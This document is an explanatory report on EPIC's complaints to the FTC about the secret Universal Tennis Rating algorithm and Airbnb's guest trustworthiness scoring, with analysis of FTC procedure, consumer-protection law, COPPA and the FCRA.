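# EPIC's complaints to the FTC about secret scores: Universal Tennis (2017) and Airbnb (2020)

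## The two complaints and the laws they invoked

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a non-profit in Washington that campaigns on privacy and regularly files complaints with regulators. In 2017 and 2020, it asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, to act against companies that scored people by methods those people could not inspect. The 2017 complaint was against Universal Tennis, whose Universal Tennis Rating (UTR) places players on a single numerical scale. The 2020 complaint was against Airbnb, which scores guests for risk before it confirms a booking.

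EPIC asked the FTC to investigate the proprietary algorithm behind Universal Tennis's ratings. Some of the rated players were under 13, and EPIC argued that a secret system for rating children was an unfair and deceptive trade practice (Posses, 2017, *Privacy Group Challenges Secret Tennis Scoring System*). A year later, EPIC (2018) urged the FTC to make the algorithm public. In its complaint against Airbnb, EPIC (2020) again alleged unfair and deceptive practices, and also alleged violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers the reports that businesses use to judge people.

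EPIC objected to hidden methods before either case. At an OECD forum in Tokyo in October 2014, its president, Marc Rotenberg, urged the organization's member states, mostly wealthy countries, to endorse "algorithmic transparency", the principle that companies and governments should make public the data processes that affect individuals (EPIC, 2014). In December 2015, speaking at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, he called knowledge of the algorithm "a fundamental right, a human right", and EPIC announced a new program on algorithmic transparency (EPIC, 2015). He argued that automated decisions were spreading through employment, education and housing, and that each step of automation made the process less transparent.

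In a 2017 statement to a Senate committee, EPIC itself linked the 2015 campaign to the Universal Tennis complaint. Through the complaint, it sought to make "all rating systems concerning individuals" open, transparent and accountable.

### How a complaint to the FTC works

The FTC's procedural rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2024), allow anyone to submit a complaint through a website, by telephone or in a signed statement, with no set form. The complainant does not become a party to any proceeding that follows. The FTC acts only in the public interest and does not take up purely private disputes.

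The agency also does not have to answer the complainant. Its investigations are generally nonpublic under the same rules, and the law firm Kelley Drye wrote of the Airbnb complaint, in *Trust in Trustworthiness Ratings*, that the FTC does not generally respond publicly to complaints from outside groups. EPIC, in *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, counted 26,000 complaints pending against Facebook alone in 2019. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from silence, because FTC staff may have studied a complaint and dropped it or may never have opened an inquiry.

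EPIC's complaints are allegations by an outside group. They come a stage before an administrative complaint by the FTC itself, which the agency can issue when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. Even an FTC complaint is not a finding that the company did so, as the agency notes in its announcements.

If the FTC does not act on a complaint, the complainant cannot appeal, as EPIC learned from its own lawsuit. In February 2012 it sued to make the FTC enforce an order against Google, which had announced that it would merge the data it held on each user across its services. EPIC relied on the FTC Act, under which a company that violates an order "shall forfeit and pay" a penalty. Judge Jackson (2012) dismissed the suit in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission*, ruling that this duty falls on the violator. EPIC's difficulty, the judge wrote,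 was "not the verb in the statute, but the subject of the verb". Ten days later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, affirmed the dismissal in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission* (2012). Both courts followed *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision under which agencies generally have discretion not to prosecute or enforce.

EPIC had a stronger basis for that lawsuit than it would have had for one over Universal Tennis or Airbnb, because the FTC had already issued a final order against Google. Jackson ruled that the court had no power to review the agency's choice. She took no position on whether Google's plan was lawful and acknowledged that EPIC's concerns "may well be legitimate".

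### Why EPIC used this route

The order at issue in that lawsuit had followed an EPIC complaint. Google launched a social network called Buzz through its Gmail service on February 9, 2010. A week later EPIC filed its *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, objecting that Google had built public contact lists from the people each user emailed most. The FTC announced a settlement in March 2011 and made it final that October. Google had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices and set up a comprehensive privacy program, which no FTC settlement had required before. It also had to submit to independent audits every two years for 20 years. The FTC mentioned EPIC's complaint when it announced the terms.

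In November 2011 the FTC (2011) announced a settlement of eight charges with Facebook, whose privacy settings EPIC and a coalition of consumer groups had complained about since December 2009. The FTC again acknowledged the complaints. Facebook agreed to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy preferences, and it too accepted 20 years of audits. The order became final on August 10, 2012 (FTC, *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc., a corporation*), after which each violation could cost the company up to $16,000.

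These were large results for a small group with no power to compel anything. But they were precedents for EPIC's method of complaining more than for its later argument about scores, because neither order depended on whether a company may keep a formula secret. In both cases the FTC's main charge was that a company had broken a promise. Google had used Gmail information for another purpose without the consent it had promised to seek, and Facebook had exposed information that it had let users mark as private.

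An older EPIC complaint is legally closer to the Airbnb complaint. In 2004 EPIC told the FTC that the data broker ChoicePoint was selling products that got around the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In the Buzz complaint, EPIC said this filing had led to the $15 million that ChoicePoint later paid. That claim should be partly discounted, because the FTC's headline for the settlement described "data security breach charges". EPIC also wrote in the Buzz complaint that it had complained about Google's cloud computing services in March 2009, and that the FTC had agreed to review the matter but had announced no formal action eleven months later.

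### The legal tools

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, and the two adjectives stand for separate tests.

A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions, which Antitrust Law Developments' *Civil Government Enforcement* quotes from the statute:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves.
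- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

EPIC's *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)* gives the standard definition of deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point that matters to that consumer. The FTC can find deception without definitive proof of harm (Antitrust magazine, 2017), but the FTC does need something misleading. A company that openly calls its formula proprietary has hidden the formula without lying about it, so a critic must find a misleading claim or a significant omission elsewhere, or prove injury under the unfairness test.

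The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is relevant to the tennis case because some of the players are under 13. It requires an online service to obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children that young. The training firm Privacy Security Academy (2023) lists the other duties. The operator must give prominent notice of what it collects, let parents review and delete it, and keep it secure. It may not require a child to provide more information than an activity reasonably needs. None of these duties requires the operator to explain a formula, so COPPA can restrict the data used in a rating but leave the calculation secret.

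The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) comes closer to what EPIC wants because it gives individuals rights they can use themselves, while Section 5 leaves enforcement to the FTC. The FCRA applies to a "consumer reporting agency", meaning one that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply reports to third parties. These reports can cover a person's character, general reputation and personal characteristics as well as credit. According to EPIC's *In re Airbnb*, the agency must show consumers their files on request and follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". These rights apply only if the company is a consumer reporting agency, and a company that scores people for its own purposes can argue that it does not supply reports to anyone.

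EPIC's other two authorities are sets of principles for artificial intelligence, and neither is binding. The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, issued the Universal Guidelines for AI at a meeting of privacy regulators in Brussels in 2018. More than 250 experts and 60 organizations have endorsed them. The twelve guidelines include bans on secret profiling and on unitary scoring, in which a government gives each citizen a single general-purpose score. The transparency guideline is the most directly relevant to EPIC's argument. As quoted in EPIC's *In re HireVue*, it gives everyone "the right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them", with access to the factors, the logic and the techniques.

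The OECD AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and endorsed by the United States, are milder. Under them, developers and users of AI "should" provide meaningful information "appropriate to the context", including a plain account of the factors and logic behind a decision so that a person it harms can challenge it. A company could arguably satisfy that with a clear explanation, without publishing its code.

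EPIC uses the unfairness test to connect these principles to enforceable law. It writes that the FTC "is expected to consider" established public policies when deciding what is unfair, and that the OECD principles are such policies. It presents the Universal Guidelines only as recommended standards. The statute gives public policy a smaller role than EPIC's paraphrase suggests. The FTC may weigh public policy as evidence, but may not make it the primary basis for a finding of unfairness.

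### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 17, 2017 | EPIC complains about Universal Tennis |
| July 31, 2017 | EPIC complains about Google's tracking of store purchases |
| 2018 | The Public Voice issues the Universal Guidelines for AI |
| 2019 | OECD member states adopt the OECD AI Principles |
| November 6, 2019 | EPIC complains about HireVue |
| February 26, 2020 | Date of the Airbnb complaint, which EPIC announces the next day |

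(EPIC's case page on Airbnb gives February 27 as the filing date. The earlier date comes from a footnote in EPIC's *In re Airbnb Supplemental Letter* (2022).)

Between these two complaints, EPIC filed one against HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates from video interviews. EPIC (2019) alleged that HireVue used an opaque algorithm and falsely denied using facial recognition. In January 2021, HireVue acknowledged the public outcry and said it would stop relying on facial analysis (EPIC, 2021).

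Neither set of AI principles existed when EPIC wrote the tennis complaint. EPIC could invoke consumer law and its own idea of algorithmic transparency, but no AI standard that the US government had endorsed. By 2020 it had such a standard, along with an argument already drafted for HireVue. EPIC reused that argument against Airbnb, and on its Airbnb page the list of OECD principles that Airbnb allegedly breached still begins "EPIC alleged that HireVue violates".

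EPIC had pressed Facebook over an undisclosed algorithm before it complained about Universal Tennis. In July 2014 it complained to the FTC about an experiment in which Facebook had altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether the emotional tone of what they read changed what they wrote. EPIC accused Facebook of deception and of breaching the earlier privacy order, but it also asked the FTC to make Facebook publish the News Feed algorithm.

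EPIC's complaint about Google in July 2017, ten weeks after the tennis complaint, challenged secrecy more directly. Google had begun matching credit and debit card purchases in stores to the online advertisements that shoppers had seen, and claimed access to about 70 percent of US card transactions through partners it would not name. It said that encryption kept individual purchases hidden, but would not release the method while it sought a patent. EPIC's *Google Purchase Tracking* objected that nobody could verify the protection. According to Privacy International's *Google links offline sales with online advertising spend*, Google replied that it used the data with consent and in encrypted, aggregated form. EPIC (2018) was still asking the FTC to act the following May.

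EPIC's April 2018 complaint, *In re Facebook and Facial Recognition (2018)*, involved an algorithm but does not belong in this group. EPIC objected that Facebook scanned people's faces without their consent and in breach of its 2011 settlement, and it would have objected even if Facebook had published all of the code.

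## Whether Universal Tennis could lawfully keep its rating method secret

Universal Tennis started in Virginia in 2008, when Dave Howell, a local tennis professional, wanted closer matches in junior tournaments. By May 2017, when EPIC filed its complaint, the company claimed more than 390,000 rated players and 4.6 million match results. In a newsletter summarizing the complaint, EPIC wrote that the company gathered results from high schools, colleges, international events and United States Tennis Association (USTA) tournaments. The company recalculated the ratings daily and published them online for commercial gain.

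EPIC objected that neither the players nor their parents could opt out. EPIC's 2020 *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce* quotes the complaint as saying that players also had no "knowledge of the actual logic used to create the rating". EPIC argued that the rating determined a young athlete's standing throughout the sport and affected chances of scholarships, education and employment. It also warned that the rating might become a basis for "social scoring" and the government rating of citizens. That warning was speculation about the future, but coaches could already use the rating in decisions about scholarships.

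EPIC alleged that Universal Tennis violated Section 5 of the FTC Act by using a "secret, unprovable, proprietary algorithm", and that it needed parental consent under COPPA before it scored children. EPIC asked the FTC to stop the scoring of children without consent, make the company publish the algorithm, and require a formal procedure for correcting scores. Only the Section 5 claim could plausibly lead to publication, because COPPA does not cover formulas.

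### What the company discloses

EPIC conceded that Universal Tennis published basic information about its method. The company, now called UTR Sports, publishes a fairly detailed outline in *Understanding the Algorithm*, which describes the UTR as a "modified elo rating system", based on the method used in chess, and explains a two-step calculation.

The algorithm first produces a match rating for each player. It uses the gap between the two players' ratings to predict what share of the games each should win. A player who does better than predicted receives a higher match rating, and the opponent's falls by the same amount. A player's rating can therefore rise after a loss. UTR Sports' *How UTR Rating Works* gives the example of a player expected to lose 6–3, 6–3 who instead loses 6–4, 6–4, winning 40 percent of the games rather than the expected 33 percent.

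The second step is a weighted average of up to 30 recent match ratings, all from the past 12 months:

UTR = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here m is a match rating, w is the weight of that match, and n is at most 30. A match has more weight if its format is longer or the opponent's rating is more reliable, mostly because the opponent plays often. It has less weight if the players' ratings are far apart or the match is old. UTR Sports' *Universal Tennis Rating (UTR Rating)* explains that the algorithm leaves out a match between players whose ratings differ by more than 2.00 when the higher-rated player wins as expected.

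To calculate a rating from this outline, a player would need to know the share of games that goes with each rating gap, how far a surprising score moves a match rating, and the weights. The company publishes none of these. Different values would produce different ratings. Suppose a player's last three match ratings, newest first, are 6.20, 6.00 and 5.60. If the weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the average is 5.96. If older matches fade faster and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, it is 6.07. Both sets of weights fit the company's description, and the player cannot tell which is closer to the one the company uses.

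Even the plain-language rules leave some doubt about which matches count. UTR Sports excludes any match in which neither player wins at least four games. Under *How UTR Rating works*, a guide for players from the national federation, Tennis Australia, an abandoned match counts once the players have completed four games between them. If a player retires injured at 3–2, the match seems to count under the Australian wording but not under the company's.

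### The comparison with Elo

EPIC's preferred alternative was Elo, because its formula is public and anyone can reproduce the ratings. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes on chess data, gives the standard formula for a player rated R₁ who faces one rated R₂:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

For a player rated 1600 against one rated 1500, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 0.64, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. After the game, the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the chess federation sets in advance and publishes. With K = 32, a win adds 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, and a loss subtracts 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5. The player's new rating should be about 1611.5 after a win or 1579.5 after a loss. If the federation lists a different rating, the player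 can prove the mistake by repeating the arithmetic.

A tennis player can check much less. She can see whether her profile lists the right matches and scores, and she can often guess whether a result should have helped her, but not by how much. Even a rise or fall in her UTR can mislead her, because older matches lose weight every day and eventually drop out, so the rating may change in a week when she has not played. A statistician with thousands of published scores and ratings could estimate the hidden numbers. But if those estimates implied a different rating for one player, nobody outside the company could tell whether the estimates or the published rating was wrong.

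Universal Tennis describes the UTR as a modified Elo system, which helps EPIC's case. The description suggests that rating systems of this type can be made public, and that secrecy is a business decision. Universal Tennis could have published its weights and kept the rest of its design secret.

EPIC's comparison with Elo does not show that plain Elo would rate tennis players as well as the UTR does. Classic Elo uses only wins, draws and losses, while the UTR also uses the margin, so a 7–6, 7–6 defeat differs from a 6–0, 6–0 one. EPIC also made looser comparisons, with the scoring tables that USA Track & Field makes available and with basketball statistics such as points and rebounds per game. The track tables do convert performances to points, but the basketball statistics are simple counts averaged per game, and they do not try to place every player in the world on one scale of skill.

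### The company's case

Universal Tennis does not seem to have replied publicly to EPIC, so any account of its defense has to rely on what it has published for other purposes.

Universal Tennis could first argue that it hides little. The results are mostly public, and the company names the factors it uses and says which way each one pushes the rating. Players already know that they can raise their rating by winning more games than expected. The part that remains secret is the part a competitor would want to copy. The company spent money building the system, and a private business does not ordinarily have to give its work away because customers are curious about it.

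Universal Tennis could add that open methods are sometimes worse. The USTA's rankings award points for each round a player reaches. Anyone can follow the arithmetic, but Abramson (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Rating Systems in the US Junior Tennis Development*, notes that such rankings often reward participation over quality of play and that a lucky draw can distort them. The USTA counts a player's best six results, so a junior whose family can pay for 24 tournaments a year has more chances to get six good ones than a junior who enters eight. The UTR corrects for the strength of each opponent, so a child from a poorer family might well prefer it even though its formula is secret.

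College coaches value the rating. In UTR Sports' *College Tennis*, Anthony Pham of the University of Colorado says it is one of the first things his staff look at when a player contacts them, though "by no means" the deciding factor. It also saves coaches from traveling overseas to watch juniors who turn out to be below their team's level. The company reports that more than 90 percent of US college coaches are on its platform.

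The same page contains some of the best evidence for EPIC. Edgar Dean Clower, the women's coach at Wyoming, describes the rating as an easy filter, saying "either you look more into a recruit or you don't". In *How UTR Rating Works*, UTR Sports tells aspiring college players that having a UTR "will be crucial to landing at the right program". These statements are promotional and come from years after the complaint, so they cannot establish what happened in 2017. But they make it hard for the company to argue that the rating is harmless information for hobbyists. If a coach drops a recruit because of her rating, she may never find out, and even if she did, she could not check the rating.

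### Whether COPPA reaches tournament results

EPIC's other claim depends on where the information comes from. According to US Youth Soccer's guide for its members, *USYS and Battlefy’s COPPA Compliance* (2023), COPPA covers a commercial website if the site is directed to children under 13 or if its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information online from a child under 13.

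The first is a poor fit because Universal Tennis rates professionals, college players and adult amateurs on the same scale as juniors, and its website serves all of them. The second raises the harder question of whether the company collects anything *from* the child.

When a child plays in a tournament, the organizers usually record the score and UTR Sports imports it. The company's *One of the scores on my profile is missing* names the USTA and the International Tennis Federation (ITF) among the outside bodies whose results it imports. A child can therefore have a profile before anyone in the family has visited the site. UTR Sports advises parents who find a profile under their child's name to "claim" it. On an ordinary reading, COPPA does not cover a rating built entirely from imported results, however young the player is.

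EPIC could answer that this reading defeats the purpose of the law. Congress wanted parents to control what commercial websites do with their children's personal information, and a public page with a child's name, results and skill rating is no less personal because a tournament desk supplied the data. That is a good argument for amending COPPA. It is a weaker one for applying the present text, and EPIC's *Children’s Privacy* itself describes the main duty as getting consent before collecting information from a child. (The FTC revised its COPPA rule in 2013 and again in 2025, so the 2013 version governed the complaint.)

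Accounts are different because someone has to enter a name and an email address. UTR Sports says on a help page that every player on its site must have an account "regardless of age", each with its own email address, and it asks parents to help children under 13 create theirs. Yet its *Privacy Policy* (2021), updated in August 2024, says that the company does not knowingly collect personal data from children under 13 and will delete any it learns it has. The policy also asks these children not to register.

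These two positions are hard to reconcile. A company that explains how to open an account for an eleven-year-old should expect to have eleven-year-old users. Its best answer is that the parent supplies the information, so the company has not collected it from the child. That would depend on who fills in the form and whether the company checks. If the child fills it in with a parent nearby, the parent's presence may not be the "verifiable" consent that COPPA requires.

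The accounts are therefore a stronger basis for a COPPA claim than the ratings. But these pages describe recent practice and do not show how the company handled accounts in 2017.

### Whether outsiders can check the rating anyway

Anyone can test the ratings' predictions without knowing the formula, by recording both players' ratings before each match and counting how often the higher-rated player wins. EPIC called the algorithm "unprovable", which was wrong if it meant that nobody could test the ratings without the formula.

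Several researchers have run similar tests. *Which global tennis rating better measures player skill?* uses the 2022 USTA junior national championships to compare the UTR with the World Tennis Number, a rival rating from the ITF. Rebecca Mayew, a certified tennis coach, and William Mayew, a Duke University business professor who studies how to measure performance, made this comparison without needing either organization's code. Abramson lists their work among four earlier studies, from 2023 to 2025, that evaluated how accurately the two systems predict results.

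UTR Sports advertises "the world's most accurate rating" in *Growing tennis*. If that claim were false, the FTC could treat it as deceptive under Section 5 without asking for the formula, because outside tests could show whether it was true. The argument that secrecy hides inaccuracy is therefore weaker for tennis than for a score whose predictions nobody can observe.

Tests of this kind measure accuracy across many matches, though, so they cannot show whether a particular player's rating is right. If the higher-rated player wins 800 of 1,000 matches, that result is useful to a tournament director, but a girl with a rating of 6.40 still does not know whether her own rating is wrong. It might be too low because an event was missing, or because the weights suit players who compete more often than she does.

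A count of correct winners can also miss an error that a whole group shares. If every junior in one isolated region had a rating 0.50 too high, the higher-rated player would still win just as often in matches between them, so the count would not change. The error would appear only when they played outsiders, or when a college coach compared one of them with a recruit from elsewhere, which coaches rely on the UTR to do.

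The results also go out of date. The ITF revised the World Tennis Number in September 2024, using more than 30 million matches from over 80 nations. A comparison based on 2022 matches therefore describes a version no longer in use. A company with a private formula can revise it without telling anyone, and researchers would have to detect the change from the ratings themselves.

A narrower remedy than the one EPIC requested would solve much of the problem for individual players. Universal Tennis could show each player the match ratings and weights used to calculate her rating. She could then recalculate the average and see which matches lowered her rating, while the company kept its formula for match ratings secret.

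### What followed for the company

EPIC returned to the subject twice in 2018. In May it urged the FTC to act on the complaint and again recommended systems like Elo, which it called "objective, provable, and transparent". EPIC could also cite a new development at the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. The Council had just updated its privacy convention to give individuals a right to know the reasoning behind the processing of their data. The FTC does not enforce that convention, so the update supported EPIC's principle more than its legal case.

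The August request to publish the algorithm was one of four recommendations that EPIC made for a series of FTC hearings on competition and consumer protection. EPIC also asked the agency to prohibit unfair and deceptive algorithms, to issue guidance on their ethical design, and to seek authority from Congress to require algorithmic transparency. The last request fits poorly with the tennis complaint, because the FTC would have had less need for a new law if existing law already banned secret ratings.

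In January 2018 Universal Tennis announced that it had new owners, that the investor Mark Leschly was its new chief executive, and that a partnership would put its rating on Tennis Channel broadcasts. By then it had more than 800,000 rated players, about twice as many as when EPIC filed its complaint.

The UTR's largest known setback came in January 2023, when the Intercollegiate Tennis Association, which governs college tennis in the United States, replaced it with a competitor, the World Tennis Number. The association had made the UTR its official rating in 2016. There is no sign that EPIC's complaint, by then more than five years old, played any part in the switch. The company's figure of more than 90 percent dates from after the switch, so coaches had not abandoned the UTR. In 2025 UTR Sports scheduled more than 125 prize-money events for the last part of its professional tour's season,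 with 18 US universities among the hosts. Tennis Australia still had its guide to the rating online in June 2026.

The company has also changed how it deals with players, without opening the formula. All users may now ask it to delete or correct their personal data, and they do not need an account to do so. It can refuse a deletion if it needs the data to provide its services. A successful request may not last either, because UTR Sports imports USTA results every 24 hours and the policy contains no promise to keep a deleted player out. For players who want to understand their ratings, UTR Sports has offered a chatbot based on ChatGPT. It was not connected to players' profiles, and the company warned that it might make things up. A graph of a full year's rating history is available only to paying subscribers, according to UTR Sports' *How is the Universal Tennis Rating (UTR Rating) calculated?*

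A player who finds a wrong score can have it fixed by reporting it with a link to the correct one. A player who disputes only the rating can send UTR Sports a note for its staff to review. The staff can edit the results, but the company states that the rating itself "cannot be altered manually".

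## Whether Airbnb could lawfully score guests' trustworthiness in secret

EPIC's complaint against Airbnb concerned a score that guests never see, unlike tennis ratings, which players can look up. EPIC therefore had to use the company's public statements and a patent to work out how the score was made.

Airbnb told customers on its website that it scores every reservation, using machine learning to "instantly evaluate hundreds of signals" and catch suspicious activity, according to Vice's *Airbnb Has Secret ‘Trustworthy Scores’*. Airbnb did not list the signals, so EPIC relied instead on US Patent 9,070,088, which Airbnb acquired when it bought Trooly, a small Californian background-check company.

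Trooly sold a rating of how trustworthy a person was for a particular job, loan or other activity. SiliconANGLE's *Trooly launches faster, cheaper background checks based on AI* (2016) reported that a check cost under $1 and took less than a minute. Most of Trooly's revenue came from "sharing economy" companies, including a babysitting service. In June 2017, an Airbnb spokesperson confirmed to Vanian (2017) that Airbnb had bought Trooly.

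### The method in the patent

*Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person* (Baveja, Dalvi and Das Sarma, 2015) describes software that scores a person when a business asks it to. The business supplies details such as the person's name, email address, phone number and date of birth. If these look fake, the software can stop and assign a low score. Otherwise it searches social networks, blogs, news sites and commercial databases for documents about the person, and it can add the word "crime" to a search to find any criminal history.

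Some of these documents will be about someone else with the same name, so the software gives each document an identity score from 0 to 1. A document with an unusual email handle that matches the guest's might score 0.9, and one with a different middle name might score 0.1.

The software then looks for signs of particular traits. The personality traits include "badness", neuroticism, narcissism and psychopathy, along with goodness and conscientiousness. The behaviors include crime, sex work, involvement with drugs or alcohol, involvement in civil litigation, and writing online "with negative language". Each trait has a dictionary of weighted words. For crime, "homicide" or "robbery" might count as 1.0 and "petty theft" as 0.4. In the simplest version, the software multiplies each document's word score by its identity score and averages the results:

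trait metric = (w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + … + wₙiₙ) / n

Here w is a document's word score, i is its identity score, and n is the number of documents. Suppose a news article containing "robbery" has an identity score of 0.9, and a page containing "petty theft" has an identity score of 0.4. The crime metric is (0.90 + 0.16)/2, or 0.53. It would be 0.90 with the article alone, so adding a second, doubtful report of theft makes the person look less criminal.

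Fixed rules, machine learning or both combine the trait metrics into a trustworthiness score. The rules might weight every trait equally or count only involvement in crime and sex work, the two behaviors that Baveja and colleagues expected a short-term lodging service to care about most.

The software can also adjust a person's score based on the people they know. It estimates how close two people are from signs such as shared friends, a shared address and how often they post on each other's profiles. If they are close enough, a friend's low score can lower the person's own. The business that requested the score then receives the final result. Someone can first check the documents that influenced it most, but this step is optional.

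EPIC's complaint, as quoted in *EPIC files complaint with FTC about Airbnb’s secret customer-scoring algorithm*, objected to the word lists in particular because people who use words about crime "could be a victim of a crime, a journalist" or something else harmless. The identity score would not protect them, since a news story about a robbery trial really is about the victim who testified, and the sentences around her name may well contain "robbery" and "assault".

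The inventors partly foresaw this problem and wrote that the software can inspect the context to determine whether the person committed the crime. But their example is ignoring the word "breast" in "breast cancer", which is much easier than telling a victim from a robber. EPIC had therefore found a plausible error in the design, though it had no figures on how often it occurred.

### What EPIC alleged

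EPIC argued that the scoring was an unfair practice under Section 5. On its case page, EPIC wrote that guests could not understand the assessments or meaningfully challenge them, and that Airbnb had not ensured that they were accurate or shown that they were unbiased. As evidence of the danger, EPIC's complaint cited sentencing algorithms that EPIC said were twice as likely to mislabel black defendants as future criminals. Those are different programs that use different data, so they are a reason to test Airbnb's scoring but not evidence that it discriminates. EPIC also accused Airbnb of deception, but its case page does not identify a misleading statement.

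EPIC alleged that Airbnb was a consumer reporting agency under the FCRA and that its score was a consumer report, because the score evaluated people's character and reputation. If so, Airbnb would have duties to guests on accuracy and would have to give them access to their files. EPIC also alleged that Airbnb had breached the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI, chiefly on transparency, fairness, accountability and accuracy.

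### Airbnb's answer

Airbnb mainly replied that it did not use the system EPIC had described. Its spokesperson, Charlie Urbancic, told Vice that Trooly had developed the patent before Airbnb bought the company. The methods in it, Urbancic said, "are not, nor have they ever been, employed by Airbnb". If that is true, most of EPIC's evidence about personality traits, word lists and friends' scores does not apply to Airbnb. EPIC would still have Airbnb's own statement about risk scores, but would know almost nothing about how the company calculates them.

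Airbnb also has a strong safety reason to screen guests in some way. A stranger who rents a whole house can do serious harm in one night, while the host may be miles away. Fortune reported on the pressure that followed a shooting at an Airbnb rental in 2019. Michael Wang, whose listing limited the number of guests and prohibited parties, said that "people lie" and that Airbnb gave hosts no customer information before a booking. Hosts who cannot vet guests themselves have to rely on Airbnb to do it.

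Criminal records are not enough to judge whether a guest is trustworthy. Airbnb warns users on a help page that public records have gaps and that databases may be out of date. A guest throwing a party for the first time may have no record. Airbnb could also argue that publishing its signals would teach dishonest guests how to avoid them. Universal Tennis cannot make that argument as easily, because a player can raise her rating only by winning more games.

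Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, accepted part of this case in The New Daily's *Choice blasts Airbnb for using ‘secretive algorithm’* (2022). She said Airbnb is a private company and can decide who uses its properties. But she called judging trustworthiness from social media "junk science", borrowing the phrase from a former Australian human rights commissioner.

### Whether Airbnb used the patented method

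A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention and does not require the owner to use it. EPIC wrote on its case page that Airbnb "uses this algorithm", but the patent alone does not show that.

Airbnb's later filings are slightly better evidence that it used Trooly's technology. In November 2018, more than a year after buying Trooly, Airbnb applied for a further patent, *Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person*, which specifically claims adjusting one person's score to account for another's. That application was pending when Urbancic described the technology as something Trooly had developed before Airbnb bought it. The patent office granted the patent in March 2021. The Australian consumer group CHOICE treated these updates as a sign that Airbnb was using and developing the algorithm. But the 2018 application was a "continuation", which seeks new claims based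 on the original description. Companies file continuations to widen their rights against competitors, so this one shows that Airbnb valued the patent but reveals very little about its software.

Airbnb had also been a Trooly customer. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Airbnb to buy background-check startup to help remove scammers* (2017) reported that Trooly had helped Airbnb authenticate users' identities since 2015. Checking identity is an early stage of the patented method, so "nor have they ever been" is a surprisingly broad denial, though it could still be accurate if Trooly checked identities in some other way.

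The most suggestive evidence comes from people Airbnb banned. For *Is Airbnb using an algorithm to ban users from the platform?* (2022), CHOICE interviewed Australians who had lost their accounts. Renae Macheda, who had only good reviews, tried to book a stay in Sydney and found that Airbnb had closed her account. The company told her that it had reviewed her case thoroughly and would not help further. Airbnb did give a reason to a masseur whom CHOICE called Rick Andrews, saying it had linked his account to online advertisements for adult services.

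Airbnb therefore acted on information from outside its platform, and on one of the two behaviors that the inventors thought a lodging company would care about. Its privacy policy allowed automated processes to restrict access because of activities "on and off the Airbnb platform". In a separate case, Vice reported that Airbnb had permanently banned a woman who had bought a house to rent out, for what the magazine called "knowing the wrong people".

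These cases resemble the patented method, but Airbnb could have reached the same results without it. Matching a phone number to an advertisement does not require a neuroticism score, and a simple rule against accounts linked to a banned person would explain the other ban. Macheda's case is consistent with almost any explanation, including a mistake by an employee.

CHOICE sent Airbnb detailed questions in 2022 and received a general statement about safety and privacy. According to CHOICE's *Why is Airbnb banning people?*, the company refused to confirm or deny that it used the algorithm in Australia. It is odd that Airbnb did not repeat its 2020 denial, which remains its only direct statement on the subject, though companies often give vague answers to critical questions. The evidence supports the claim that Airbnb used outside information to ban people, but it does not establish that Airbnb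 calculated the patented score.

### Whether the FCRA covers the score

The FCRA dispute depends less on the patent, because Airbnb admits that it scores reservations in some way. It depends on definitions in 15 U.S.C. 1681a. EPIC's case page cites the definition of a consumer reporting agency as section 1681(f) instead of 1681a(f), and omits its opening condition. In the official text from GPO, the US government's publisher, the agency must act "for monetary fees, dues, or on a cooperative nonprofit basis".

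The agency must also supply its reports to third parties, but there is no evidence that hosts receive the score. Airbnb seems to keep the score to itself and use it to confirm or refuse bookings.

EPIC's best response is that a confirmed booking is a report. The definition of a consumer report in Counsel Stack's *Definitions; rules of construction* covers any "written, oral, or other communication" by an agency that bears on a person's character or reputation. When Airbnb confirms a booking, the host learns that the guest has passed its screening, and Airbnb earns a fee. The argument is clever but probably too broad, because it would turn any online marketplace that blocked suspicious buyers into a consumer reporting agency, even though its sellers pay for customers, not reports.

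Recent court decisions make the argument harder. NCLC's *Data Gatherers Evading the FCRA May Find Themselves Still in Hot Water* describes three federal appeals rulings in 2019 that let companies sharing data on consumers escape the act. In one of these disputes, Justia's *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters Corporation*, the trial court had ruled that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency. If companies that pass information to others can fall outside the definition, a company that keeps its score to itself has an easier defense. (NCLC, a consumer law center, points out that escaping the FCRA has a cost, because the act then no longer shields a company from claims under state law.)

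The use of the score for holiday bookings is a smaller obstacle to treating it as a consumer report. A consumer report must serve credit, insurance, employment or another purpose that section 1681b permits. One such purpose is a legitimate business need for information in a transaction that the consumer initiates, such as a request to rent a house for the weekend. The statute excludes reports based solely on a company's own dealings with the consumer. That exclusion would cover a score built only from Airbnb reviews and past stays, but not one that included social media posts.

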